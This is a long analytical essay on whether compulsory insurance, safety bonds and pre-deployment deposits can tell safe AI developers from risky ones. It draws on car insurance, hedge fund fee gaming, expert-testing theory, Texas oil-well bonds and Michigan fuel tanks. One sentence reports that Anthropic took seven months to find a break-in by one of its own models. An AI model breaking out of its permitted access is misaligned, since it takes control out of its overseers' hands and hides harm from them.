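Many proposals would make insurance compulsory. Trout argues that this eliminates adverse selection, and *On the Road Again*, a study of minimum car-insurance requirements, notes that people often see compulsory cover as the solution to it. If everyone must buy the same full cover at the same price, safe customers can't drop out. In the example with 10% risky customers, everyone would pay 14.72. A safe customer would pay 1.92 more than its expected claims, and a risky one would pay 17.28 less.

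However, a developer with no choice of policy can't reveal its risk through that choice, so compulsory full cover ends screening as well as adverse selection. An insurer that wants to charge risky developers more has to identify them itself through underwriting. Trout expects insurers to do this for AI by modelling the causes of accidents and monitoring developers, as nuclear insurers do with power plants. If they can, compulsory insurance may still produce different premiums for safe and risky developers.

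A compulsory scheme could leave developers some choice. Suppose every developer must have $100 billion of protection but may keep the first $5 billion of any loss itself if it can prove it has the money. With yearly risks of 0.1% and 2%, keeping that part would cost the safe developer an average of $5 million a year and the risky one $100 million. If the regulator set the discount for keeping it at $50 million a year, only the safe developer would accept, again assuming that both care only about average profit.

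Competition between insurers would undo this. Once insurers saw that only safe developers kept the first $5 billion, they would cut the price of covering the other $95 billion to the safe rate, which is $95 million a year. A risky developer would then keep the first $5 billion too, since its total cost would be $195 million a year, compared with $2 billion for full cover at its own rate. To prevent this, the regulator would have to limit the discount and stop insurers from basing prices on which option a developer chose, so safe developers would still be paying for risky ones even after identifying themselves.

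### Do people who buy more cover have more accidents?

The theory predicts that, among customers who look identical to the insurer, those who buy more cover will have more accidents. Car insurance is a convenient place to test this, because insurers record both the policies their customers choose and the claims they make.

Chiappori and Salanié (2000), in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets*, studied French drivers who had held a licence for one to three years. French law requires drivers to insure against harm to others, but lets them choose whether to cover damage to their own car. Using almost everything the insurers knew, the researchers predicted which drivers would buy the wider cover and which would have accidents, then checked whether those who bought more cover than expected also had more accidents than expected. They also grouped drivers with the same observable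 characteristics and looked for a link within each group. None of these tests found a link between buying more cover and having more accidents.

One explanation is that new drivers don't yet know how good they are. Cohen (2005), in *Asymmetric Information and Learning*, found that new customers of an Israeli insurer who chose more cover had more accidents, but only if they had enough years of driving experience. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. A Japanese study found no link for either beginners or experienced drivers, according to Cohen and Siegelman (2010), in *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets*. Chiappori, Jullien and colleagues, in *Asymmetric information in insurance*, found a link in another set of French data.

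Like the beginners, AI developers have no record from which to learn their own rate of catastrophes, though they have plenty of experience of small failures. If the French result is a guide, a developer's choice of catastrophe cover might reveal very little about its risk of catastrophe, even if it reveals something about more ordinary risks.

Even a clear link between cover and accidents would be hard to interpret because, as Chiappori explains, both adverse selection and moral hazard produce one. If a heavily insured AI developer had a bad year, it might have been riskier to begin with, or it might have taken less care because it was insured. Claims records can also mislead, since a driver with a large deductible has no reason to report a small accident. Similarly, a developer with a large retention would file fewer claims than a fully insured developer with the same failures.

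Outsiders can also mistake information the insurer already has for information only the customer has. Robert Puelz and Arthur Snow found in the 1990s that a Georgia insurer's customers who had accidents tended to have chosen lower deductibles, as the theory predicts. Georges Dionne, Christian Gouriéroux and Charles Vanasse repeated the analysis with data from Quebec, controlling more fully for what the insurer could already observe, and found that a driver's accidents no longer helped to explain the choice of deductible. A regulator that compared AI developers' policies without seeing the insurers' files could make the same mistake and conclude that the menu had revealed information the insurers already had.

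Insurance for long-term care shows that the prediction can fail even when customers have private knowledge. Finkelstein and McGarry (2006), in *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information*, used a 1995 survey in which about 5,000 older Americans estimated their chance of moving to a nursing home within five years. Their average estimate was 18%, and 16% of them moved to one in that time. People who gave higher estimates were more likely to enter a home and more likely to have insurance, even after the researchers accounted for the insurers' own predictions. So these people knew something about their risk that the insurers didn't, and they apparently used it when deciding whether to buy insurance.

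Yet the people with insurance were no more likely to enter a nursing home than similar people without it. Finkelstein and McGarry traced this to a second group of buyers, who were cautious or wealthy. People who always wore a seat belt were about 5 percentage points more likely to have insurance and about 6 points less likely to enter a nursing home. These buyers wanted protection and were also safer than average, so they offset the people who bought insurance because they expected to need it.

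AI companies could differ in the same way. Cautious managers might test their models thoroughly and also buy a lot of insurance, while reckless ones might do neither. Turning down cover would then be a sign of a taste for risk, whereas in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model it would be a sign that the developer was safe. An observer would have to know how cautious each company was before inferring anything from its choice of policy.

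The study's results are also somewhat encouraging for underwriting, because the insurers' predictions tracked who entered a nursing home much more closely than people's own estimates did. Each 10-point increase in the insurers' prediction went with a 4-point increase in actual admissions, compared with less than 1 point for people's own estimates. But the insurers' model drew on long experience of which older people need care. There are only a handful of leading AI developers and no AI catastrophes to learn from, so nobody can yet build a comparable model for them, or check whether the dangerous developers or the careful ones buy the most cover.

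## Fund managers who hide rare losses: when results cannot tell good from bad

Instead of designing a menu of contracts, a regulator could wait and reward the developers whose systems cause no harm, much as investors pay fund managers for good returns. But Foster and Young's *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010) showed that managers with no skill can collect a large part of the fees meant for skilled ones by taking a small risk of ruin, which doesn't show in the fund's returns until the ruin happens.

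### How to fake a good record

*The Hedge Fund Game* (2007), an earlier version of the paper, explains the trick with an imaginary manager called Oz, who has no skill and raises $100 million. Government bonds pay 4%, and Oz promises to beat them by at least 10 percentage points. He charges 2% of the fund each year, plus 20% of any return above 4%.

Oz sells options that each pay the buyer $1 million if a particular unlikely event happens by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. The event has a 10% chance, so each option sells for $100,000. Oz sells 111 of them and puts the proceeds and the fund's original $100 million into government bonds, which is enough to cover the payouts. If the event doesn't happen, the fund ends the year with $115.5 million. If it does, Oz pays the buyers $111 million and the investors are left with about $4.5 million.

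Before fees, the investors earn on average about what the bonds alone would have paid. Yet Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and he can expect to collect more than $19 million in fees over that time.

An unskilled manager can use the same trick to copy any record. Suppose a skilled manager beats the bonds by 3% a year for ten years, leaving the fund 1.34 times as large as if it had held only bonds. An unskilled manager can sell options that produce the same result with probability 1/1.34, or 74%, and wipe out the fund otherwise. Copying a manager who beats the bonds by 10% a year works 39% of the time. More frequent reporting doesn't prevent this, because a manager who reports daily can take a much smaller risk each day and still have a 74% chance of lasting the ten years.

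Foster and Young doubted that real managers do anything this transparent, but thought that some probably used more sophisticated versions. They cited a finding that many stock funds have returns like those from selling insurance against a market crash, though this doesn't prove that the managers intended it. An honest manager who wrongly believes he is skilled has the same incentive to risk rare, large losses, and his investors fare just as badly.

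### Why delays and penalties don't stop it

An unskilled manager can still profit from faking returns when his pay is held back. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund gets nothing for ten years and then receives 20% of whatever the fund has earned beyond the return on bonds. If the bonds double in value, an unskilled manager who fakes an extra 3% a year has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million. Otherwise he goes unpaid, but he bears none of the fund's losses. A clawback, which takes back earlier bonuses after a crash, leaves him with much the same gamble.

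Investors could also make the manager put his own money into the fund, but he might offset that risk with private trades elsewhere. Even if he can't, an unskilled manager expects to finish with 74% as much as a skilled one, the same ratio as before.

Any penalty that keeps out the unskilled manager also keeps out the skilled one. Suppose each manager has to put $100 million of his own money in escrow, where it earns the bond return, and forfeits it if the fund crashes. The skilled manager could have invested that money himself and made an extra $34.4 million over ten years, so he will run the fund only if the fees exceed that amount. The unskilled manager has a 25.6% chance of losing the $100 million and a 74.4% chance of collecting the fees, so he breaks even when the fees are $25.6 million divided by 0.744, which is also $34.4 million. A larger penalty raises both managers' minimum fee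 by the same amount.

Rewards for results can also lead skilled managers to choose worse investments. *On the Failures of Bonus Plans* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2015) describes an investor who gives extra money to whichever of two firms earns more. Each firm can buy either a bond that always pays 5% or one that pays 5.1% with probability 60% and nothing otherwise. The second bond pays only 3.06% on average, but it beats the safe bond six times in ten, so both firms buy it.

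### Which of this applies to AI developers

The argument against penalties mostly doesn't apply to AI developers. It depends on the fact that skilled investors give up higher returns when their money sits in escrow. Skill at safety doesn't raise the return a developer could earn on its cash, and a developer that cuts corners may well have more profitable uses for its cash than a careful one.

The difference strongly affects which bond sizes only a safe developer would post. In the earlier example, where capital cost both developers 5%, the bond had to be between $7.1 billion and $9.8 billion. If capital costs the risky developer 7% and the safe one 5%, the range widens to between $5.6 billion and $9.8 billion. If it costs the safe developer 7% and the risky one 5%, no bond separates them, just as investors cannot separate good fund managers from bad ones.

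Oz gets his good years by accepting a 10% yearly chance of ruin, but a risky AI developer can look safe for years without any such scheme, because catastrophes are rare. Skipping safety tests also saves it time and money. If a catastrophe does happen, a judgment-proof developer, like Oz, bears only part of the loss.

Foster and Young also worried that unskilled managers would flood the industry, because starting a fund costs little compared with the fees managers can earn. This is less of a concern for frontier AI, where a new competitor needs billions of dollars.

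A regulator can do more about secrecy than about the other assumptions. According to *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, postponed bonuses and clawbacks won't stop the gaming unless investors can also see what managers are buying and selling. Lagziel and Lehrer mention another way to change the result, from He and colleagues, in which the manager's own deposit absorbs the fund's losses and the fund closes once they reach a set level. A regulator could similarly suspend an AI developer after a run of small failures, but that would do nothing about a catastrophe that came without warning.

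### What a clean record proves

Suppose an observer thinks that a developer is equally likely to be safe, with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing harm, or risky, with a 2% chance. The safe developer gets through a year without harm with probability 0.999 and the risky one with probability 0.98. Each clean year therefore multiplies the odds that the developer is safe by 0.999/0.98, or about 1.019. The number of clean years needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 is

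ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.98) ≈ 156

| Years without harm | Chance of this if safe | Chance of this if risky | Odds that the developer is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 82% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 50 | 95% | 36% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 156 | 86% | 4% | 20 to 1 |

For the rarer harms considered earlier, with yearly chances of 0.001% and 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 years. A single harm immediately multiplies the odds that a developer is risky by 20 in the first case and by 100 in the second, but this evidence comes only after the harm has occurred.

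Together, ten developers would accumulate 156 clean years in under 16 calendar years. That would be good evidence that all ten are safe rather than all ten risky, but it would hardly help anyone pick out one risky developer among nine safe ones.

An approximation called the *rule of three* gives a similar answer without assuming two types. If *n* independent trials produce no events, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, because a rate of 3/*n* would produce a clean record only about 5% of the time. So 150 clean years would rule out a 2% yearly risk, and 3,000 would rule out 0.1%. The safety case described at the start sets a limit of one in ten million a year, which would require 30 million clean years.

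These figures also hold only if the risk stays the same from year to year. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a clean record with last year's model may be weak evidence that the next one is safe. The rule is more useful for everyday failures. An AI agent that completes 3,000 similar jobs without an error probably fails at fewer than one in 1,000 such jobs. Near misses could add data on rarer harms if they have the same causes as the catastrophes.

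### Contracts that need no record

A bond can separate safe developers from risky ones on the day they post it, because each developer can work out its expected loss before anything goes wrong. The regulator can then tell them apart by their choices, instead of waiting more than a century for their records to show the difference.

A bond fails to separate safe developers from risky ones if the risky developer expects to get its money back before the harm comes to light. If a dangerous flaw takes three years to cause damage and the regulator returns the bond after one, the bond costs the risky developer no more than the safe one. The bond can also fail if the chief executive expects to have left by the time the harm appears. The company would lose its money, but the executive who chose to post the bond, much like Oz, would keep any bonus earned in the meantime.

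It also fails if the developer is wrong about its own risk, and contracts are bad at detecting this. In *Contracts and uncertainty*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) imagine that Alice wants to hire an expert, Bob, who either knows the probabilities of some future events or knows nothing about them. They prove that the ignorant Bob would accept any contract that the informed Bob would.

A simple contract shows why. Alice pays Bob a fee to name the less likely of two outcomes, and fines him $16 million if the one he names happens. If Bob knows that the two are equally likely, he has a 50% chance of paying the fine, so he won't accept a fee below $8 million. But if Alice offers $8 million, a Bob who knows nothing about the odds can also accept without expecting to lose money. He can pick an outcome by tossing a coin, which gives him a 50% chance of paying the fine whatever the true odds are.

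The theorem doesn't rule out safety bonds. Alice has to attract every informed expert, whatever he knows, whereas a regulator wants to deter developers who know they are dangerous. *Contracts and uncertainty* (2007) notes that separation is often feasible when the people involved know the probabilities. But the regulator can't expect to find a contract that attracts all the developers who know their own risk and deters all those who are guessing.

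*Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) describes one exception, which depends on limiting the possible risk levels. Suppose everyone agrees that a developer's risk is either 0.1% or 2%, with equal probability. A developer that doesn't know which will act as if its risk were 1.05%, and Alice can write a contract that is attractive at 0.1% and at 2% but not in between. Real risks can take any value, so this exception has little practical use here.

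The exception in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) is more relevant because it treats expertise as the ability to find things out. Suppose one of Alice's two outcomes has a 75% chance, but nobody knows which. After signing, an expert can run a study that identifies the likelier outcome three times in four, which cuts his chance of paying the fine from 50% to 37.5%. If the study costs $1 million, his total expected cost is $7 million, so he accepts a fee of $7.5 million. A charlatan who can't run the study, and who considers both possibilities equally likely, expects to pay $8 million and refuses.

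However, a charlatan who is 90% sure which outcome is likelier expects to pay only $4.8 million, so he accepts even if he is wrong. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that if every expert would accept a contract, charlatans with some beliefs would accept it too. In AI, too, such a contract would deter developers that realise they are guessing but not overconfident ones. It might also need a very large penalty. If a round of safety testing costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a penalty by 0.1 percentage points, the penalty must exceed $10 billion for the testing to pay for itself.

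Alice can also have two experts compete. Barreras and Riascos (2019), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose paying each expert according to how much better his forecast scores than his rival's, plus a small bonus. An informed expert expects to receive at least the bonus. An uninformed expert who always prepares for the worst assumes his rival is informed, so he declines. But two uninformed experts who give the same forecast both collect the bonus, and AI developers that rely on similar tests could easily make the same mistake. The scores also barely differ when the harm is rare. If each point of the score is worth $1 billion, a developer that correctly forecasts a 0.1% risk would earn only about $720,000 more on average than one that forecasts 2%.

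### Taking the deposit before any harm occurs

In the 2008 version of *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young concluded that skilled managers would have to distinguish themselves by something other than their track records. For an AI developer, that could be an inspection of the system before release, and the developer's deposit would depend on the result.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) proposes a deposit of this kind for the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Developers would post capital before deployment and lose it if they deployed a system without independent safety certification, even if no harm followed.

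In Tan's model, two identical developers each decide whether to deploy first. The system is worth *A*, costs *I* to deploy, and is safe with probability *π*. The developer that comes second gets a share *S* of the value. If the system is unsafe, both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Since waiting wouldn't spare either of them that cost, *D* doesn't affect which position is better, and they race however bad the catastrophe would be. A deposit *K* does affect the choice, because only the first developer can lose it. Deploying first becomes worthwhile once *A* reaches

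(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *K*) / (*π* × (1 − 2*S*))

Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and the second developer gets nothing. Without a deposit, the developers race once the system is worth $111 billion. A $50 billion deposit raises that threshold to $117 billion. To make them wait as long as is best for them jointly, the deposit has to be 2*D*, where *D* is the cost of global ruin. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, but argues that a smaller deposit would still help.

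The formula understates the deposit's effect. It assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if the system is unsafe, which has a 10% chance here. Under the rule Tan describes, a developer that deploys without a certificate would be certain to lose it. If the loss is certain, a $50 billion deposit raises the threshold to $167 billion, and the ideal deposit when *D* is $1 trillion falls from $2 trillion to $200 billion. Even so, Tan warns that a developer might consider winning the race worth the loss of the deposit.

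If a developer thinks its system is safer than its rival's, deploying first also looks like a way to prevent a catastrophe. In Tan's model, each percentage point of perceived difference in catastrophe risk adds 1% of *D*, the harm from a catastrophe, to the value of deploying first. If *D* is $1 trillion, that is $10 billion. Two developers that each believe they are the more careful one will both hurry more.

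The deposit alone doesn't separate safe developers from risky ones. A developer that fails certification can hold its system back and forfeit nothing, so a risky developer has no reason not to apply repeatedly. If a certifier rejects 80% of risky systems and each attempt is independent, a risky developer has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries.

A stricter rule would take the deposit whenever the certifier rejects a system. Suppose a certificate brings lighter treatment worth $500 million, and applying ties up the deposit for a year at a capital cost of 5%. The certifier wrongly rejects 5% of safe systems and correctly rejects 80% of risky ones. A safe developer expects a benefit of $475 million and an average loss of 10% of the deposit, including the capital cost, so it will apply if the deposit is no more than $4.75 billion. A risky developer expects a benefit of only $100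 million and an average loss of 85%, so a deposit above about $118 million will deter it.

| Safe systems rejected | Risky systems rejected | Deposit must exceed | Deposit must not exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | $0.12 billion | $4.75 billion |
| 30% | 80% | $0.12 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 5% | 10% | $3.0 billion | $4.75 billion |
| 5% | 5% | No deposit works | No deposit works |

With a good certifier, the range is far wider than for a bond that depends on a catastrophe, because the chance of losing the deposit is no longer tiny compared with the cost of capital. The calculation depends on the certifier's two error rates, not on the probability of catastrophe. If the certifier rejects safe and risky systems equally often, the deposit is useless.

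The inspector could be an insurer. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models professionals who use AI and promise to compensate clients for errors they fail to catch, with an insurer backing part of the promise. In the model, the insurer's money helps the promise separate competent firms from incompetent ones over a wider range of jobs, but only to the extent that the insurer audits the firms. For example, a firm might have $2 billion of its own and an insurer with $10 billion that charges a fair premium. If the insurer's audits reveal the firm's competence half the time, up to $7 billion counts towards separation, compared with only the firm's own $2 billion if the insurer doesn't audit.

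Someone also has to measure how often the certifier is wrong. A few years without a catastrophe among certified systems would provide as little evidence about the certifier as about the developers. By the rule of three, showing that the certifier passes fewer than 1% of dangerous systems would require it to reject all of about 300 systems known to be dangerous. Researchers could build faulty systems for this test, but a certifier that catches planted faults might still miss those that arise by accident.

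## Bonds for Texas oil wells and insurance for fuel tanks

Oil wells and fuel tanks are much easier to inspect than AI systems, and American states have long required their owners to post bonds or buy insurance. Two of these requirements changed abruptly enough for economists to measure the effect. Accidents fell sharply after both changes, but there are three different possible explanations.

A bond or insurance requirement might drive out the firms most likely to cause harm (*selection by risk*), drive out the firms that can't afford it, however safe they are (*selection by wealth*), or keep the same firms in business but make them safer (*improved care*). Only selection by risk could be screening, and only if firms act on what they privately know about their own risk. An insurer that turns a firm away after looking up its accident record is underwriting rather than screening.

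### The Texas bond requirement

An operator that has finished with an oil well has to plug it so that oil, gas and brine don't leak into groundwater. If the operator goes bankrupt first, it leaves an *orphan well*, which the state may have to plug. Texas used to require bonds from only some operators, but in June 2001 it extended the requirement to all of them.

Operators could deposit cash or buy a *surety bond*. With a bond, a surety company promises to pay the state if the operator doesn't plug its wells. The surety charges the operator a yearly premium and can demand repayment of anything it pays out. A bankrupt operator can't repay, so the surety has good reason to check its customers. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set premiums based on a driller's ability to cover environmental costs and its history of safe operation.

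The required bonds were fairly small. The House Research Organization's *Amending financial security requirements for oil and gas well operators* (2003), an analysis for Texas legislators, lists a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells and $250,000 for 100 or more. An operator could instead post $2 per foot of depth for each well.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the state's oil industry, applied the rule as each operator's yearly licence came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. Operators couldn't choose their renewal month, so Boomhower could compare the output of firms that already had bonds with that of firms that didn't yet need them. To measure departures, Boomhower compared the months before and after the rule began, and checked that nothing similar had happened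 in Louisiana.

The online appendix to Boomhower's paper gives the share of producers that left the industry each year, by size. The years run from March to February.

| Producers, by output | Left in the year before | Left as the rule took effect | Left in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
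| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

The rule drove out roughly 6% of producers, nearly all of them small. Unusually few left the following year, so the rule may partly have hastened exits that would have happened anyway.

Small firms also sold or gave up many of their drilling leases. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases changed operator that year, compared with 9.0% in the years on either side. Most of the output went to larger firms with better environmental records. The smallest 80% of firms produced about 5% less once they had bonds.

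The environmental improvement was much larger than the fall in output. Small firms that left the industry before the rule orphaned about nine wells for every 100 leases they had operated, while those that left after a year or more under the rule orphaned about three. Violations of water-protection and plugging rules fell by a third among small firms and by a quarter overall. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs, or by 51% when Boomhower used Louisiana as the comparison.

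### Risky firms, poor firms or more careful ones

In Texas the poorest firms were also the most dangerous. Before the rule, the smallest 80% of firms committed about three times as many violations per lease as the industry as a whole. A rule that excluded poor firms regardless of their records would therefore also have reduced pollution.

Wealth probably mattered. A fifth of Texas producers took in less than about $27,000 a year, so a $25,000 bond posted in cash would have tied up roughly a year's revenue. Arscott (2025) pointed out in *Direct Testimony of Robert Arscott, Ph.D* that some operators can realistically post only cash, which can cost them 10% or more a year, and that they have to pay for the plugging before they get the deposit back. Arscott was testifying for a New Mexico association of oil producers that opposed larger bonds there.

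Texas did try to spare safe firms that were poor. An operator with a clean record that couldn't buy a bond at a reasonable price could instead pay a "good guy" fee of $1,000 a year. But by 2003, according to supporters of a bill to relax the rules, only a handful of operators had been able to use this exception. They also said bonds had become more expensive since September 11, 2001. If they were right, some safe firms may have left because they were poor or needed a surety at a bad time. Opponents of the bill replied that the fee wouldn't cover even a quarter of the cost of plugging one well.

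The small drillers with the worst environmental records also left the market, so there was some selection by risk. But the sureties could check those records, so underwriting may explain the departures just as well as the drillers' private knowledge of their own risk does. To find screening by private risk, a researcher would have to compare firms with the same wealth and public record, and show that the ones that left were more dangerous in ways the sureties couldn't see. Boomhower's data don't allow that comparison.

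The data do suggest that firms took more care. The share of small firms that left was about 8 percentage points higher than in the year before. If these additional firms held a proportionate share of the leases, their violation rate would have had to be nearly five times the small-firm average for their departure alone to cut violations by a third. That is possible, but it seems more likely that some of the firms that stayed also became more careful or got rid of their worst leases. The fall in orphan wells is harder to interpret, because bonded firms had more reason to plug their wells before leaving, but the firms most inclined to abandon wells may already have gone.

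Blowouts can't settle the question, because half of the records lack the permit number needed to match them reliably to a firm.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) comes closer to separating the three explanations. In the late 1980s the federal government began requiring petrol stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund that paid for clean-ups. An owner typically paid about $100 a year for each tank, however old or rusty it was, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost.

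By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. In 2004, one large insurer's basic yearly premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year early. Yin and colleagues estimated that bringing the replacement forward would cost the station about $2,700.

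The study covers about 236,000 tanks over 14 years. The table shows how many of every 100 sites reported a leak in an average year, before and after Michigan's change. The table leaves out 1995.

| State | All sites, 1990–94 | All sites, 1996–2003 | Sites open throughout, 1990–94 | Sites open throughout, 1996–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.5 | 2.6 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Illinois | 5.2 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
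| Indiana | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 3.8 |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Over eight years, that amounts to more than 3,000 leaks avoided. The average leak cost $125,000 to clean up.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout. This is good evidence of improved care, because site closures can't explain it. These sites had 16% fewer tanks in use after the change, while the number in Illinois and Indiana stayed almost the same. They also stopped accumulating tanks more than 20 years old, while such tanks became 31% more common at similar sites in Illinois.

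The other half came from the sites that closed. The ones Michigan lost had been more likely to leak, though it didn't lose a larger share of its sites than Illinois did. This is selection by risk, based on facts an insurer could find out, such as a tank's age and material.

The study can't show whether insurance screens owners by risks that only they know about, and Yin and colleagues chose the setting partly because it rules out such screening. Owners' choices between state and private cover revealed nothing about their risk. While a state fund existed, it was so cheap that safe and risky owners alike used it, and once Michigan closed its fund to new claims, all owners there had to buy private cover.

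Selection by wealth probably mattered less than in Texas. Insurance cost most stations an extra $1,000 to $3,000 a year, which is little compared with the $100,000 to $200,000 it took to set one up. But poorer owners may have had older tanks, and the study has no data on owners' finances.

Underreporting could also explain a fall in recorded leaks, since a privately insured owner pays a higher premium after reporting one. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely because concealing a suspected leak could cost an owner $11,000 a day, and the state required an inspection whenever an owner removed a tank. A more serious doubt is that Michigan began with more old tanks than its neighbours, so it had more room to improve.

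### Moving the danger to a firm with nothing to lose

Holding firms liable without making them set money aside can attract firms with few assets to dangerous work. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. A large company that expects huge claims can hand the dangerous task to a small, separate firm. By the time workers fall ill, that firm may have few assets or no longer exist.

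Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability law in the early 1970s to a rise in the number of small corporations entering risky industries. This is selection by wealth in reverse, because the prospect of liability draws in the firms least able to pay. The evidence is indirect, since entry figures can't show whether a particular firm was riskier than its rivals or whether any firm became less careful. Small firms might also have entered because liability raised large firms' costs and made it easier to compete with them.

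A later study of accidental pollution, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, supports only part of this account. It found that under strict liability, which makes polluters pay even if they weren't negligent, small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number hadn't necessarily grown. After allowing for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted strict liability, the study also found that it made releases less frequent and less severe.

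An AI company could do something similar by letting a thinly funded subsidiary run its riskiest agents. A bond can prevent this if it is large enough and the law requires it from whoever runs the system, as Texas requires of well operators.

### What happens when the bond is too small

Texas's blanket bonds covered only a fraction of the likely costs. An operator with 1,000 wells could post $250,000, or $250 a well, while plugging a well and cleaning up the site cost the state about $14,300 on average. Bonds have continued to fall short elsewhere. Public Citizen's *Fueling Failure* examined large oil and gas companies that went bankrupt between 2018 and 2020. The companies had bought $281 million in bonds but estimated their environmental liabilities at $1.6 billion. They controlled more than 57,000 wells, so the bonds came to about $4,900 a well. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and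 End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000.

Suppose an operator's last well would cost $60,000 to plug, and the operator has no other business or assets to protect. If it has posted a $60,000 bond, it gains nothing by walking away, but if it has posted only $5,000, it saves $55,000. Until it walks away, the smaller bond costs it no more than it costs an operator that intends to plug its well. Both will post the bond, so the regulator can't use it to tell which one will walk away.

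Requiring the same bond for every well causes a different problem, because the amount is too high for some wells and too low for others. In 2025 New Mexico considered a flat bond of $150,000 for each inactive or barely productive well. The state's own plugging costs had ranged from $31,000 to $778,000 per well. At the low end, an owner would have had to post nearly five times the cost of plugging the well. At the high end, an owner could have saved $628,000 by abandoning the well and forfeiting the bond.

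Arscott argues that low bonds matter less than these figures suggest, because an operator that abandons a well can also lose its permission to work in the state. In New Mexico, operators have done about 95% of the plugging. The argument is persuasive for a company that expects to keep drilling, but not for one whose wells are nearly exhausted. The threat of losing permission to operate may also help explain why such small bonds had such large effects in Texas. An operator there had to satisfy a surety, deposit cash or qualify for an exception to stay in business, so it could lose far more than the amount of the bond if a surety refused it.

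Low bonds also encourage firms to transfer old wells to other firms. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells earning little revenue are especially likely to go to firms that also earn little. Wells that change hands produce about as much afterwards but are less likely to be plugged. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Texas had nearly 8,900 orphan wells more than two decades after the bonding law.

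Raising bonds to realistic levels again favors wealthy firms, and states come under pressure to soften that effect. When the federal government raised its bonds for drilling on public land, Wyoming set up a state-backed pool, starting with $45 million, to provide guarantees. Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Fights Biden Rule* (2025) called the pool vital for small developers, which make up about 80% of the state's operators. Such a pool can keep safe but poor firms in business. But if it charges every firm the same, it will have the same weakness as Michigan's old fund.

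### Why wells and tanks are easier than AI

Michigan had about 25,000 sites with underground tanks in 1990, and roughly 1,600 of them reported a leak each year, so an insurer could find out within a year or two whether its prices were right. Texas had more than 8,000 oil and gas producers, so a surety that misjudged one of them would lose little. Insurers of the most advanced AI would have fewer customers and fewer losses to learn from.

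Leaks are also hard to hide for long. Owners had to install leak detectors, state inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's sites each year, and buyers of petrol stations normally tested the soil first. But AI failures can go unnoticed even by the company responsible. Anthropic, for example, took seven months to find a break-in by one of its own models.

The clean-up costs were known well enough for an insurer to set a price, but an AI failure could cost anywhere from a few hours of an engineer's time to more than the company is worth. Regulators would also struggle to define what triggers payment, which can be contentious even for oil wells. *Rebuttal Testimony of Douglas Emerick* (2025) warns that unclear definitions in New Mexico's proposed rules could become "open-ended triggers" for demanding larger guarantees.

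An insurer could also judge much of a tank's risk from its age, its material and whether it had one wall or two. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* cites a Californian study in which more than 75% of leaks came from tanks or pipes over 15 years old. Nobody knows of a comparably simple predictor of AI catastrophes, and insurers have struggled to price even ordinary cyber risk for individual firms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists a risk's predictability and novelty among the factors that determine whether insurers manage to reduce harm. Both are unfavorable for advanced AI, whose risks are new and hard to predict.

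Tank owners could also buy equipment proven to reduce their risk. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more than a basic one and saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. AI developers have no equivalent product to buy, though they could run more tests, monitor their models more closely or delay a release. An insurer would need evidence that these steps reduced the risk before it could offer lower premiums.

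Excluding poor firms may also help less in AI than it did in Texas, where the firms excluded were mostly the worst polluters. The AI companies that could most easily post a large bond are also building the most capable, and so perhaps the most dangerous, models. A uniform bond could drive out a university laboratory or a small start-up while barely affecting these companies.

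## Nuclear operators who insure one another, and the plan to copy them for AI

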